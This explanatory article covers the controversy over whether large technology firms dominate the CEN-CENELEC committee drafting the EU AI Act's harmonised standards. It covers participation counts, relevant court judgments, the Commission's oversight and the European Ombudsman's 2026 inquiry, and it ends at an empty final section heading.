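# 'Standards capture': the dispute over who writes the EU AI Act's technical standards

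## How private committees came to write the AI Act's standards

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets its heaviest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or an AI component that keeps a medical device safe. The Act states these requirements in broad terms and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Two private organisations, CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical engineering), write these standards. Their members are the national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France.

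Campaign groups and some academics say that large technology firms and consultancies dominate the drafting, a charge known as "standards capture". The term adapts an older one, "regulatory capture", in which a regulated industry bends regulation away from the public interest and in its own favour. The standards bodies and the European Commission, the EU's executive, answer that the work needs industry's knowledge and that the Commission checks the result.

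### Goals in the law, details in the standards

The arrangement goes back to a Council resolution of 7 May 1985, which set out the New Approach. Differences between national product rules had held back trade between member states. Under the New Approach, EU legislation contains only "essential requirements", the goals for safety and other public interests that a product must meet, and private standards bodies work out the technical means. A manufacturer whose product meets the requirements affixes the CE mark and can then sell it anywhere in the Union. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) traces how the AI Act adopted this model.

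A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body writes at the European Commission's request to give detail to an EU law. Following one is voluntary, but it can bring a legal benefit called presumption of conformity. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In its public guidance on AI standards, the Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, meaning that an authority that doubts the product has to disprove its conformity.

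The AI Act's essential requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, transparency towards users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider, the firm that develops the system and puts it on the market, must also run a quality management system. These provisions leave much undefined. For example, a provider must reduce its system's remaining risks to an acceptable level, but the Act gives no measure of "acceptable". A standard on risk management can supply a procedure for deciding which risks are acceptable, which gives the people who draft it some influence over the decision.

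### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

A harmonised standard starts with a standardisation request, in which the Commission formally orders standards and sets out what they must cover. The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request on AI on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, and replaced it in 2025 with a version that matched the final law. The request covers ten areas, from risk management and the quality of datasets to conformity assessment. Both versions are available through the Commission's public register. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots, and relies on a code of practice for them instead.

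The standards are drafted by JTC 21, the joint technical committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. The Danish standards body runs its secretariat. To take part, an expert joins a national standards body, usually with the employer paying the membership fee, and then asks for a place in a European working group. Gornet and Maxwell stress that anyone can apply, whether from a company, a research institute or a public body, or on their own account. The Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides that the secretariat prepared for national governments, describes participants from more than 20 countries, including large and small businesses, researchers, consumer representatives and NGOs.

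These experts write the text and settle it by consensus. Four recognised stakeholder organisations may also speak: ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers, ECOS for the environment and SBS for small firms. The EU funds all four. (EU documents call them "Annex III organisations", after an annex to the EU's Standardisation Regulation. The AI Act has an Annex III of its own, which is a list of high-risk uses.)

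European Commission officials attend too. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, the Commission said that seven of its staff were registered with JTC 21 as observers and counsellors. Five of them work in the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. The officials explain the law and comment on drafts, but do not write the text and cannot vote. In February 2025, about a dozen officials also went through all the draft standards in a single review.

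Outsiders see little of the drafting. JTC 21 shares its minutes and list of participants only with the participants. According to the Ombudsman's September 2025 letter opening the inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Commission cited personal data protection and copyright as the reasons for not making the minutes public. The public gets an overview of the work programme and a newsletter, which CEN-CENELEC credit to a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness.

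That changes at the public enquiry, when the national standards bodies open a mature draft to comment from all interested parties. These bodies manage the replies, and the JTC 21 secretariat has asked them to make sure the comments reflect a national consensus. It therefore helps an objector to win over the mirror committee, the group within each national body that decides the country's position on JTC 21's work.

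Only the national bodies then vote on the text. Individual experts, the Commission's counsellors and the four stakeholder organisations have no vote. Companies have no vote either, but their staff can sit on the mirror committees that decide how each country votes.

After a successful vote, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, but it does not yet carry any special weight under the AI Act. The Commission must first assess whether it fulfils the request and gives the level of protection the Act requires. The Commission relied on outside consultants for earlier laws, but for this one it plans to use its own staff from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, its science service. Its main power at this stage is to refuse the standard. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere with the technical content as long as the drafters have followed the proper procedure and the text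 matches the law.

If the assessment is favourable, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. The Journal does not publish the text of the standard, which CEN and CENELEC hold is protected by copyright. A member state or the European Parliament can still lodge a formal objection, after which the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

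### International standards from SC 42

JTC 21 writes some standards itself and adopts or adapts others from SC 42, the AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It can do this under two long-standing agreements, the Vienna agreement between CEN and ISO and the Frankfurt agreement between CENELEC and IEC. Gornet and Maxwell report that, across all fields, almost 33% of CEN's publications come from ISO and 73% of CENELEC's from IEC. An existing international standard takes precedence as the basis for a harmonised one, unless it cannot meet the Commission's request. Because countries outside the EU take part in SC 42, people with no stake in EU law can shape the text that gives effect to it.

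The exception has already affected the AI Act's standards. SC 42 produced ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), a standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system the Act requires, and asked for a new European standard instead.

### Higher stakes than for toys or machines

A provider may ignore the standards, but it would then have to show, requirement by requirement, that its own method satisfies the Act, which takes longer and costs more. Gornet and Maxwell consider it "difficult if not impossible" in practice for a manufacturer to take this route.

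The AI Act also requires few outside checks. Its Annex III sorts sensitive uses of AI into eight groups. For seven of them, including hiring, education and policing, Article 43 has providers assess their own systems with no outside body involved, so a maker of hiring software uses the standard to judge its own work. Providers in the eighth group, biometric systems such as facial recognition, may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where available, common specifications, which are rules the Commission may write when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated.

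Harmonised standards have mostly dealt with safety, sometimes with health and more rarely with the environment. Gornet and Maxwell call the AI Act the first attempt to bring fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination, into the product safety approach. A toy standard can set a limit for a chemical and name the laboratory test for it, but whether a hiring system discriminates may depend on the job, the applicants and the employer's reasons. Gornet and Maxwell argue that violations of rights are too specific to their context for a technical standard to certify their absence, and that a court has to decide. They still think standards can help spread good practice.

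The presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act's own requirements, so a rejected applicant can still sue under discrimination law even if the provider followed every clause of the standard. But whoever writes the standard must decide which biases a provider has to look for and how much testing is enough, and those are decisions about rights. The Ombudsman made the same point to the Commission, writing that the drafters would face "broader discretionary choices" about how high-risk systems should work. The legislators partly recognised this. Article 40 of the Act requires participants in standard-setting to seek a balanced representation of interests, though not to achieve it.

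### What the Court of Justice has held

Two judgments define the legal status of harmonised standards. The earlier one arose from a dispute over crushed rock that Irish Asphalt supplied to James Elliott Construction, which used it to build a youth facility in Ballymun, Dublin. Floors and ceilings cracked, the repairs cost €1.5 million, and an Irish court found that the rock contained pyrite and did not meet the Irish version of a harmonised standard on aggregates. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it had jurisdiction to interpret such a standard.

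In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it had jurisdiction to interpret a harmonised standard, because a standard with a reference in the Official Journal "forms part of EU law". Although a private organisation had drafted the standard, the judges treated it as a necessary measure for implementing an EU directive, one that the Commission had "initiated, managed and monitored". Critics of the AI process rely on this wording, which ties the Commission to how a standard is made as well as to the finished text. But the Court also held that the standard did not bind the Irish court on how to prove a breach of contract.

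In the later case, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, and it refused. On 5 March 2024 the Court annulled the refusal. It repeated that harmonised standards form part of EU law and found an overriding public interest in their disclosure. CEN-CENELEC responded the same day with a statement titled *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024). That claim is compatible with the judgment, which dealt with the public's right to see documents and left copyright in place. Neither case was about who sits on the committees or whether outsiders may read the minutes.

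### The timetable now in force

The Commission's 2023 request gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025 to deliver the standards, and they missed that deadline. The JTC 21 secretariat gave the deadline under the amended request as August 2026, while the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives it as August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. They published the first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. The secretariat has attributed the delay to the technical complexity of the work, the time needed to reach consensus and the large number of experts new to drafting standards.

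The EU's legislators responded by postponing the law's deadlines. On 8 July 2026 they adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities. The duties for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and biometrics, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI that is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

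A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The 2026 regulation takes machinery out of the AI Act's main regime and requires the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has AI standards of its own, manufacturers may rely on those that JTC 21 has written for the AI Act, once the Commission has cited them. The Commission must also ask the standards bodies, without undue delay, for further standards to help firms that have to comply with both the AI Act and a product law.

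## The case that industry dominates the drafting

Critics made this charge before JTC 21 had drafted anything. In July 2021, a month after CEN and CENELEC set up the committee, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius called standardisation "arguably where the real rule-making" would occur in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. They warned that industry lobbying, which is common in standards bodies, might make the standards quite different from the requirements in the law. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) draws on their work and raises the concern that the standards may favour large companies over citizens and small firms.

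*Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025) likewise says that large companies dominate the process. Two of the paper's nine authors work for a testing company, which could gain from the mandatory independent audits the paper recommends.

### Who holds the seats

The best-known headcount comes from *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The JTC 21 secretariat had not answered the group's request for a list of participants, so it searched LinkedIn for people who said they worked on JTC 21, or whom others described as involved, and added a few names from conference profiles and similar pages. The group also interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standardisation, several of them anonymously.

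The search found 143 people. Corporations employed 54 and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. The remaining 29 fell outside these groups. The list is incomplete and relies mostly on what people say about themselves online.

More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, most of which had only one person on the list. Nearly a quarter, or about a dozen people, worked for US companies. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each. By this count, industry and consultancies had a majority, but the largest technology firms were far from having one. To argue that those firms dominate, Corporate Europe Observatory relies on how they use their seats.

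The group also examined three mirror committees, using membership lists that the national bodies publish. In France, industry held more than half the seats, academics and researchers 18% and civil society 4%. The British committee had 89 members, over half of them from industry, about a fifth from academia and two from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry, and branches of the Dutch company Philips outnumbered civil society organisations.

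Mélanie Gornet, Winston Maxwell's co-author on the article discussed above, had better access. She joined the French standards body for her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), and could see the register of JTC 21's working group 4. That group was drafting the "AI trustworthiness framework", which JTC 21 then planned as the main standard for the AI Act. The group had 218 registered members, and transnational companies employed almost a third of them. Gornet puts the private sector's share at three in four, but she counts everyone outside government and academia as private, including consumer groups and trade unions.

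Few of the people on such lists draft any of the standards. One of Gornet's interviewees estimated that about fifteen people were active across all of JTC 21's working groups. An officer in a national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that around twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote standards. Both spoke anonymously, and their figures are guesses. If they are roughly right, a company that pays one employee to work on standards full time can have influence far out of proportion to its share of the list.

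### How a large firm gains more than one voice

Much of the evidence comes from interviews. Between April and October 2024, Gornet and the sociologist Hélène Herman interviewed 16 JTC 21 experts from large technology companies, small firms, universities, consumer groups and public authorities. Ten had joined through the French standards body. The thesis does not name the experts or the companies they criticised.

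A company with offices in several countries can join the national standards body in each. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described this. Each membership lets the company seek a place for another expert in the European working groups and gives it a voice in another mirror committee.

Extra voices matter because JTC 21 works by consensus, which Gornet's interviewees understood as agreement by roughly two thirds, with no strong opposition backed by good reasons. Objections from several countries look like broad opposition even when the objectors all have the same employer. One interviewee recalled seven people from seven countries raising their hands within seconds to object to a proposal, and all seven worked for the same team leader. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory an almost identical story, so both accounts may come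 from one witness. But Dornier described experts from one company defending each other's comments while representing different countries, and two more of Gornet's interviewees reported similar behaviour.

Other participants find it hard to challenge such coordination. At plenary meetings, experts need to show only their name and country, and the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct restricts what they may reveal about each other's affiliations. One of Gornet's interviewees feared that pointing out a shared employer could lead to expulsion from the meeting. The same person said most working groups now ask members to display their employer.

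Consultants need not say which client is paying them. Corporate Europe Observatory found several people from both Deloitte and Ernst & Young on JTC 21 and could not tell whose interests they represented. Its more serious claim, that large companies pay consultants to sit on national bodies in countries where the companies have no office, rests on unnamed sources. Gornet's interviewees also described companies hiring consultants to speak for them without disclosing it. One interviewee, who worked in industry, said that both American and Chinese companies did this, the Chinese more often.

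A company's employee can also lead a country's delegation. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Microsoft staff regularly headed at least three delegations, including Ireland's. The head must present the position agreed at home, which limits the post's value to a company. But one of Gornet's interviewees said that plenary debates often depart from the plan, forcing the head to improvise. An anonymous JTC 21 expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that a delegate can also abstain in a way that prompts others to object.

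Microsoft and the Irish standards body hosted the February 2024 plenary at Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. Corporate Europe Observatory regards the Dublin meeting as a display of soft power, but does not trace any decision to either event.

Supplying the first draft gives a company a more direct advantage. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that work on a standard often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can submit it. The closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. Small firms can do this too. One of Gornet's interviewees, who runs a small firm, said that getting its concepts into a standard created a better market for its product.

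Drafting can also start outside Europe, in the international committee SC 42. By November 2024, SC 42 had published 31 standards, while JTC 21 had published none of its own. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. A progress chart that JTC 21 published in autumn 2024 rated more than a third of its planned standards as highly or very highly similar to international ones. Seven of those international standards had a named editor, and six of those editors worked for companies, two of them at Microsoft and one at IBM.

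The four recognised stakeholder organisations can join JTC 21 directly, but have no automatic place in SC 42. Dornier added that even if admitted, they would need twice the resources to follow both committees. By contrast, one of Gornet's interviewees estimated that about 80% of JTC 21's experts also worked in SC 42. European experts can still reject what SC 42 sends them, as they did with parts of ISO/IEC 42001.

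Several of Gornet's interviewees from outside the large companies said that those companies used their influence to delay standards or keep them vague. One said that an expert could spend three hours disputing a single paragraph until the others gave up and left. But according to the same interviews, some civil society experts also wanted general standards, because they thought transparency would protect rights better than fixed technical limits. Large companies also do not always act together, and Chinese firms sometimes sided with academics to block American proposals.

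### The cost of taking part

An earlier discussion paper, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), examined why so few civil society groups take part. It drew on interviews with a small number of experts, mainly members of JTC 21 working groups, and on workshops and polls with civil society organisations. Most of the experts described barriers high enough to prevent meaningful participation, including the time required, the complexity and opacity of the process, and the dominance of industry voices.

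The Ada Lovelace Institute calls its findings inconclusive. The researchers had trouble finding interviewees because the names of JTC 21's experts are generally not public. In the civil society workshop, few participants knew enough about AI and European standardisation to feel confident contributing, which limited the evidence but also illustrated how hard it is for civil society to take part in standardisation.

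According to Gornet's interviews, a busy working group may meet every week for two to four hours, and one expert who tried to follow all the groups in both JTC 21 and SC 42 spent up to 11 hours a week in meetings. Large companies pay staff to do this work. Academics often do it on top of their normal jobs and have to apply for grants to cover travel. They get little career benefit, since standards do not name the people who wrote them. Some academics told Gornet they were putting their careers at risk.

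Taking part in the drafting is demanding even for organisations with funding. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, the trade union confederation, told Corporate Europe Observatory that gathering feedback while taking part in meetings was a full-time job. An anonymous expert from a non-profit said it had taken nine months to get access to documents. Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, acknowledged that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profits, even when non-profits mobilise everything they can.

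The civil society representatives who do attend told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were active in the working groups and were improving the protection of fundamental rights. But they have less influence later, when national bodies vote and they cannot.

### Why a balanced committee would not be enough

More funding and more seats could reduce these problems. A separate argument is that some of the decisions should not be left to private committees at all, even well-balanced ones.

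The Ada Lovelace Institute bases this argument on the EU's own principle that political choices in product law should stay with the legislator. In its 2015 handbook on standardisation, the Commission says that the legislator should decide the maximum permitted exposure to a hazard, and warns that imprecise requirements could give political power to the standards bodies. The EU's law on recreational boats follows this approach by setting noise limits in decibels.

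The AI Act has no such limits for risks to fundamental rights and uses words such as "acceptable" instead. Writing about the draft Act, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that engineering knowledge cannot fill this gap because there is no agreed unit for measuring a risk to rights. Whether a practice violates someone's rights usually depends on the context, as Gornet and Maxwell also argue, and on the balance between competing rights and interests.

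Choosing a fairness measure is difficult because different measures can give different results. Gornet gives the example of COMPAS, software used in the United States to predict whether offenders will commit another crime. It was unfair to African Americans by one measure and fair by another.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 out of 100 in group B. The software labels 50 people in group A as high-risk, of whom 40 reoffend, and 20 people in group B, of whom 16 reoffend. The high-risk label is therefore correct 80% of the time in both groups. But among the people who do not reoffend, the software wrongly labels 10 out of 50 in group A (20%) and 4 out of 80 in group B (5%). Someone who does not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be labelled high-risk in group A as in group B.

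When groups reoffend at different rates, imperfect software cannot produce equal results for them on every such measure, so someone has to decide which kind of error matters more. How to summarize error rates is also a choice. Gornet notes that averaging a facial recognition system's error rates can hide very poor results for one group when results for the others are excellent. A standard that prescribes the average would therefore allow a disparity that comparing the best and worst groups would reveal.

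Even if large companies, small firms, academics and civil society each held a quarter of JTC 21's seats, with equal funding and votes, they would still have to choose between these measures, and the people affected could not vote them out. Berendt and colleagues point out that neither the European Parliament nor the member states could veto the result. Both can, however, lodge a formal objection with the Commission. A better-balanced committee would be less likely to make a choice that served one industry, but it would still lack a democratic mandate to make that choice.

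Some organisations that would gain seats on a balanced committee share this view. ANEC, the consumer body, has advised against using harmonised standards to define or apply fundamental rights. Giorgi sees some advantage in leaving technical details to standards, but told Corporate Europe Observatory that "you can't give [decisions about] fundamental rights to private organisations". The Ada Lovelace Institute supports more funding for civil society, yet doubts that wider participation would supply the political and legal guidance the Act leaves out.

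The committee could try to avoid the problem by writing standards that set out procedures but no limits. Gornet favours this and argues that standards can describe good practice, list the available measures and require companies to report their results. But if a standard sets no limit on bias, the political choice of how much is acceptable moves from a private committee to the provider, a private company. Most providers of high-risk systems will also assess their own compliance.

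The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests returning such choices to public institutions by having the Commission write common specifications, or by having a public benchmarking institute take up the questions JTC 21 avoids. Member states would at least have to approve common specifications. But some of Gornet's interviewees thought the Commission lacked the technical expertise to write them and would turn to the same JTC 21 experts.

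## How the Commission and the standards bodies answer, and what the Ombudsman found

The Commission first answered these charges on 8 January 2025, in reply to questions from Corporate Europe Observatory, which published the answers alongside *Bias baked in*. The Commission gave a fuller defence in February 2026, when the European Ombudsman was investigating a complaint from the same group, and attached a statement by CEN and CENELEC. The Commission does not deny in either reply that industry has a large part in the drafting, but argues that the work requires it, that civil society has an unusually strong presence, and that no standard gains legal effect without the Commission's approval.

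### Why industry has a central role

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledges that most of JTC 21's participants came from industry and calls this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. In 2026 the Commission cited a survey with a different result. It also gave two reasons for industry's role. The first is that turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes people who know how AI systems work. Requiring a test for biased data, for example, protects nobody if no engineering team can carry it out. The second is that companies are the main users of the finished standards.

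CEN and CENELEC focus more on how they reach agreement. In *Bridging legislation and innovation*, Amirifar and Collot, who both work for CEN and CENELEC, describe a consensus-based process that gives industry, academia, small firms and societal groups a voice. They argue that bringing these groups together produces a shared interpretation of the law. But they also say that some topics, such as trustworthiness, still lack scientific consensus. On those topics, technical knowledge cannot settle what the standard should require.

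These reasons justify giving industry seats on the committee, but not any particular share of them. An engineer who builds hiring software knows how to test it but may know little about how discrimination occurs in hiring, and the engineer's employer benefits if the required test is cheap.

The Commission also answered narrower criticisms of the plenary at Microsoft's Dublin office and the use of international standards. It said that the national standards body chooses the venue and that the next plenary took place at the university in Bath. It also said that some international standards may suit EU law, partly because many European experts helped to write them.

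### Civil society's place in JTC 21

In January 2025 the Commission said that clearly more civil society experts, especially in law and fundamental rights, were involved in the AI standards work than in work on other safety rules. As well as ANEC and ETUC, it named 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online; Equinet, a network of public equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit. It gave no figures. The comparison is plausible, but other safety standards have rarely dealt with fundamental rights, so their level of civil society involvement is easy to exceed.

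The four recognised stakeholder organisations all follow the AI work. In its 2026 reply, the Commission describes their roles and the average EU grants they receive each year, which cover all their standards work, not only AI.

| Organisation | Speaks for | Role in JTC 21 | Average yearly grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | Leads Working Group 2 | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in all working groups; co-chairs the Inclusiveness task group | €1.37 million |
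| ECOS | Environment | Appears to monitor the work without joining technical discussions | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | Chairs the Inclusiveness task group; active in several working groups | €366,000 |

The EU has also funded projects to bring in more people from civil society and small firms, as well as StandICT.eu, which supports individual experts.

SBS's position is the most influential of these. Working Group 2 is responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important for the Act. The group produced the first finished standard, EN 18286. According to CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, ANEC's experts contributed to it from the beginning. However, SBS represents businesses. It can defend small AI providers against large ones, but a small provider may want to avoid expensive tests for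 discrimination just as much as Microsoft does.

SBS and ETUC also started the Inclusiveness task group in January 2023. It meets every month, and its members include civil society organisations, a few industry representatives and the Commission. The group helps produce a free newsletter with about 500 subscribers. One issue of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) covered a Commission consultation on reporting serious AI incidents and a three-year extension for an EU forum on standards policy. The task group has also proposed measures to make the drafting more inclusive, but in its reply the Commission says only that they are on CEN-CENELEC's online platform, which requires a login.

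The Commission admits that the four organisations still face obstacles. An official June 2025 evaluation of the EU's standardisation law found that EU funding mostly offset their costs. But they had difficulty contributing to international standards and thought patchy participation at national level reduced their influence in Europe. The evaluation attributed their difficulties to the length and cost of the process, how standards bodies govern themselves, and a lack of awareness and skills. ETUC's average grant of €366,000 has to cover all its standards work, while its representative described following the AI work as a full-time job.

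Pressure to finish the standards has made wider participation harder. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) reaffirmed their commitment to "inclusive" standards and, in the same announcement, asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. This may well have been the fastest approach, but it favoured organisations that could already afford to take part.

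### What the Commission checks

The Commission's strongest argument is that the drafters, whoever they are, cannot give their own text legal effect. The Commission also monitors the drafting. Standards bodies normally report to it once a year, but under the AI request they must report every six months. Each report must describe how CEN and CENELEC have helped the relevant groups to take part effectively. Even so, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it held no official statistics on how many participants came from industry, consultancies, public authorities, universities or civil society.

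The Commission says that having its seven observers in the meetings avoids a problem under earlier laws, when consultants who assessed the standards often found faults that forced a rejection or a rewrite.

In the review of February 2025, officials compared every draft with a checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC had agreed. Among other things, the checklist asks whether a standard:

- is consistent with EU legislation
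- avoids interpreting legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably
- is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices
- contains reproducible tests that can demonstrate compliance objectively
- sets requirements for the product and its design, and not for the company's competence or resources.

The officials found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission plans to use the same checklist for its final assessment.

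This review is good evidence that the Commission's oversight is real, because officials objected to parts of the drafts while JTC 21 could still change them. But the criteria the Commission describes are for checking the drafts against the law, which is vague on the points that worry critics most. Suppose a standard requires a simple, reproducible test for bias that misses discrimination against small groups. The standard could be clear and verifiable, and the Act's wording might not rule it out. The Commission's review would then leave the choice of test to the drafters.

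Rejecting a standard would also leave companies without the presumption of conformity on that subject until someone wrote a replacement. After years of delay, this gives the Commission a reason to accept an imperfect text. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission said it was not planning to write common specifications as a substitute, although it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps caused by the delays.

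The other safeguards come late. The public enquiry starts only when a draft is mature, and if a member state or the European Parliament formally objects to a standard, the Commission judges its own decision to cite it.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory took its case to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the Commission therefore has a duty to ensure the drafting is open and accountable. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name the clients they represent, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. It proposed rules similar to those for the Commission's own expert groups.

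The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry (case 1974/2025/MIK) on 26 September 2025. She sent the Commission 13 questions and asked to inspect documents, including the results of any interim reviews and a list of JTC 21's members and their employers.

In her opening letter, the European Ombudsman challenged the Commission's statement, in its January 2025 reply, that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce, or for the way they produce it. She found this hard to reconcile with recent case law, in particular the *James Elliott* judgment, which refers to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies.

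In January 2025, the Commission said that it was "only empowered to review standards once they are drafted". In its reply of 12 February 2026, it said that this quotation was incomplete, because the same passage had mentioned its power to endorse or refuse a standard. It also went well beyond the earlier statement by accepting responsibility for detailed monitoring and recognising that it had a "central role" before, during and after the drafting. It still regarded the technical content as the responsibility of CEN and CENELEC.

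The Commission also listed the improvements it had made since *James Elliott*, including a new template for standardisation requests, guidance for officials on checking standards, and a handbook on European standardisation. But the handbook it cites dates from 2015, before the Court gave its judgment in October 2016.

### The quarrel over secrecy

Under CEN and CENELEC's internal rules, working documents should not leave the bodies that cooperate in their work. The two organisations told the Ombudsman that they had nevertheless done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a JTC 21 website, a LinkedIn group and the newsletter. The Commission had earlier pointed out that anyone who wanted to see the minutes could join a national standards body and ask to take part. But participants must follow the same confidentiality rules, so they could not publish the minutes.

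Corporate Europe Observatory had already used the EU's law on access to documents, on 12 May 2025, to ask the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission replied on 28 August that the department in charge did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory did not use its right to ask for a review of that answer.

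The access law applies only to documents that an institution holds, and the Commission did not consider itself to hold the minutes, although its staff could apparently read them. In January 2025 it said that the minutes went onto CEN-CENELEC's online platform after each meeting, and in 2026 it said that five officials in the AI Office unit could open JTC 21's folders there.

The Commission's answer on affiliations is easier to accept, but it reveals a weakness in the oversight. The Commission says the platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, so officials cannot use it to check whether experts from several countries share an employer.

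The Commission also argues that it need not release the documents because the Court of Justice's 2024 judgment on disclosure covers only standards cited in the Official Journal, and not drafts, experts' contributions, agendas or minutes, which have no legal effect. It adds that releasing preparatory material would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, and that the access law requires it to refuse access in such cases unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

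There may still be a public interest in the earlier documents even if the Commission is right about the limits of the judgment. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, points out that the Court took no position on that question. When the Ombudsman asked whether the standards' effect on fundamental rights created such an interest, the Commission described its own checks, the public enquiry and the right of member states and Parliament to object.

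The commercial argument is also stronger for late drafts than for a list of the experts' employers. CEN and CENELEC's members sell the finished standards, so free access to a late draft could cost them money. The Commission's other reason, data protection, may justify withholding names, but the standards bodies could still publish the number of experts from each company.

If disclosure begins only when a standard is cited, the public can read the standard once it has legal effect but cannot find out who argued for a weaker requirement while there is still time to oppose it.

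### The decision of November 2026

By April 2026 the dispute had narrowed. In her letter, the Ombudsman thanked the Commission for its detailed reply, which she said had clarified how officials monitored the drafting and tried to make it inclusive. She still had concerns about transparency. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for documents about the drafting.

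The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the official summary, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration (failure by an EU institution to act properly). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation.

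She was less satisfied with transparency. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more open, and made a series of suggestions, which the summary does not list. The European Ombudsman's press release two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), highlighted this part of the decision.

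The decision clears the Commission of maladministration but does not settle whether industry has captured JTC 21. The Ombudsman has no authority over private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC. The complaint alleged that large technology companies prevailed in the drafting, but the summary reports no finding on that point. It credits the Commission with trying to increase civil society's participation, but does not find that participation is balanced. When the Ombudsman made the finding about substantive review, CEN and CENELEC had published only one of the Act's standards, so the evidence was largely interim checks and the Commission's plans.

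The suggestions are not binding, but EU institutions usually follow them. In April 2026, Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* reported Anjinho's figure of 78% for suggestions followed. In this case the Commission's agreement would not be enough, because CEN and CENELEC control the documents and would have to change their practice. The Commission has some leverage because it writes the standardisation requests and helps fund both organisations.

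The law may also change. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, reported in October that the Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the Standardisation Regulation of 2012. Most of the powers that the Commission described to the Ombudsman come from the 2012 regulation, and replacing it gives the EU's legislators a chance to directly require the standards bodies to be more open.

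## Do the numbers and the finished text show capture?

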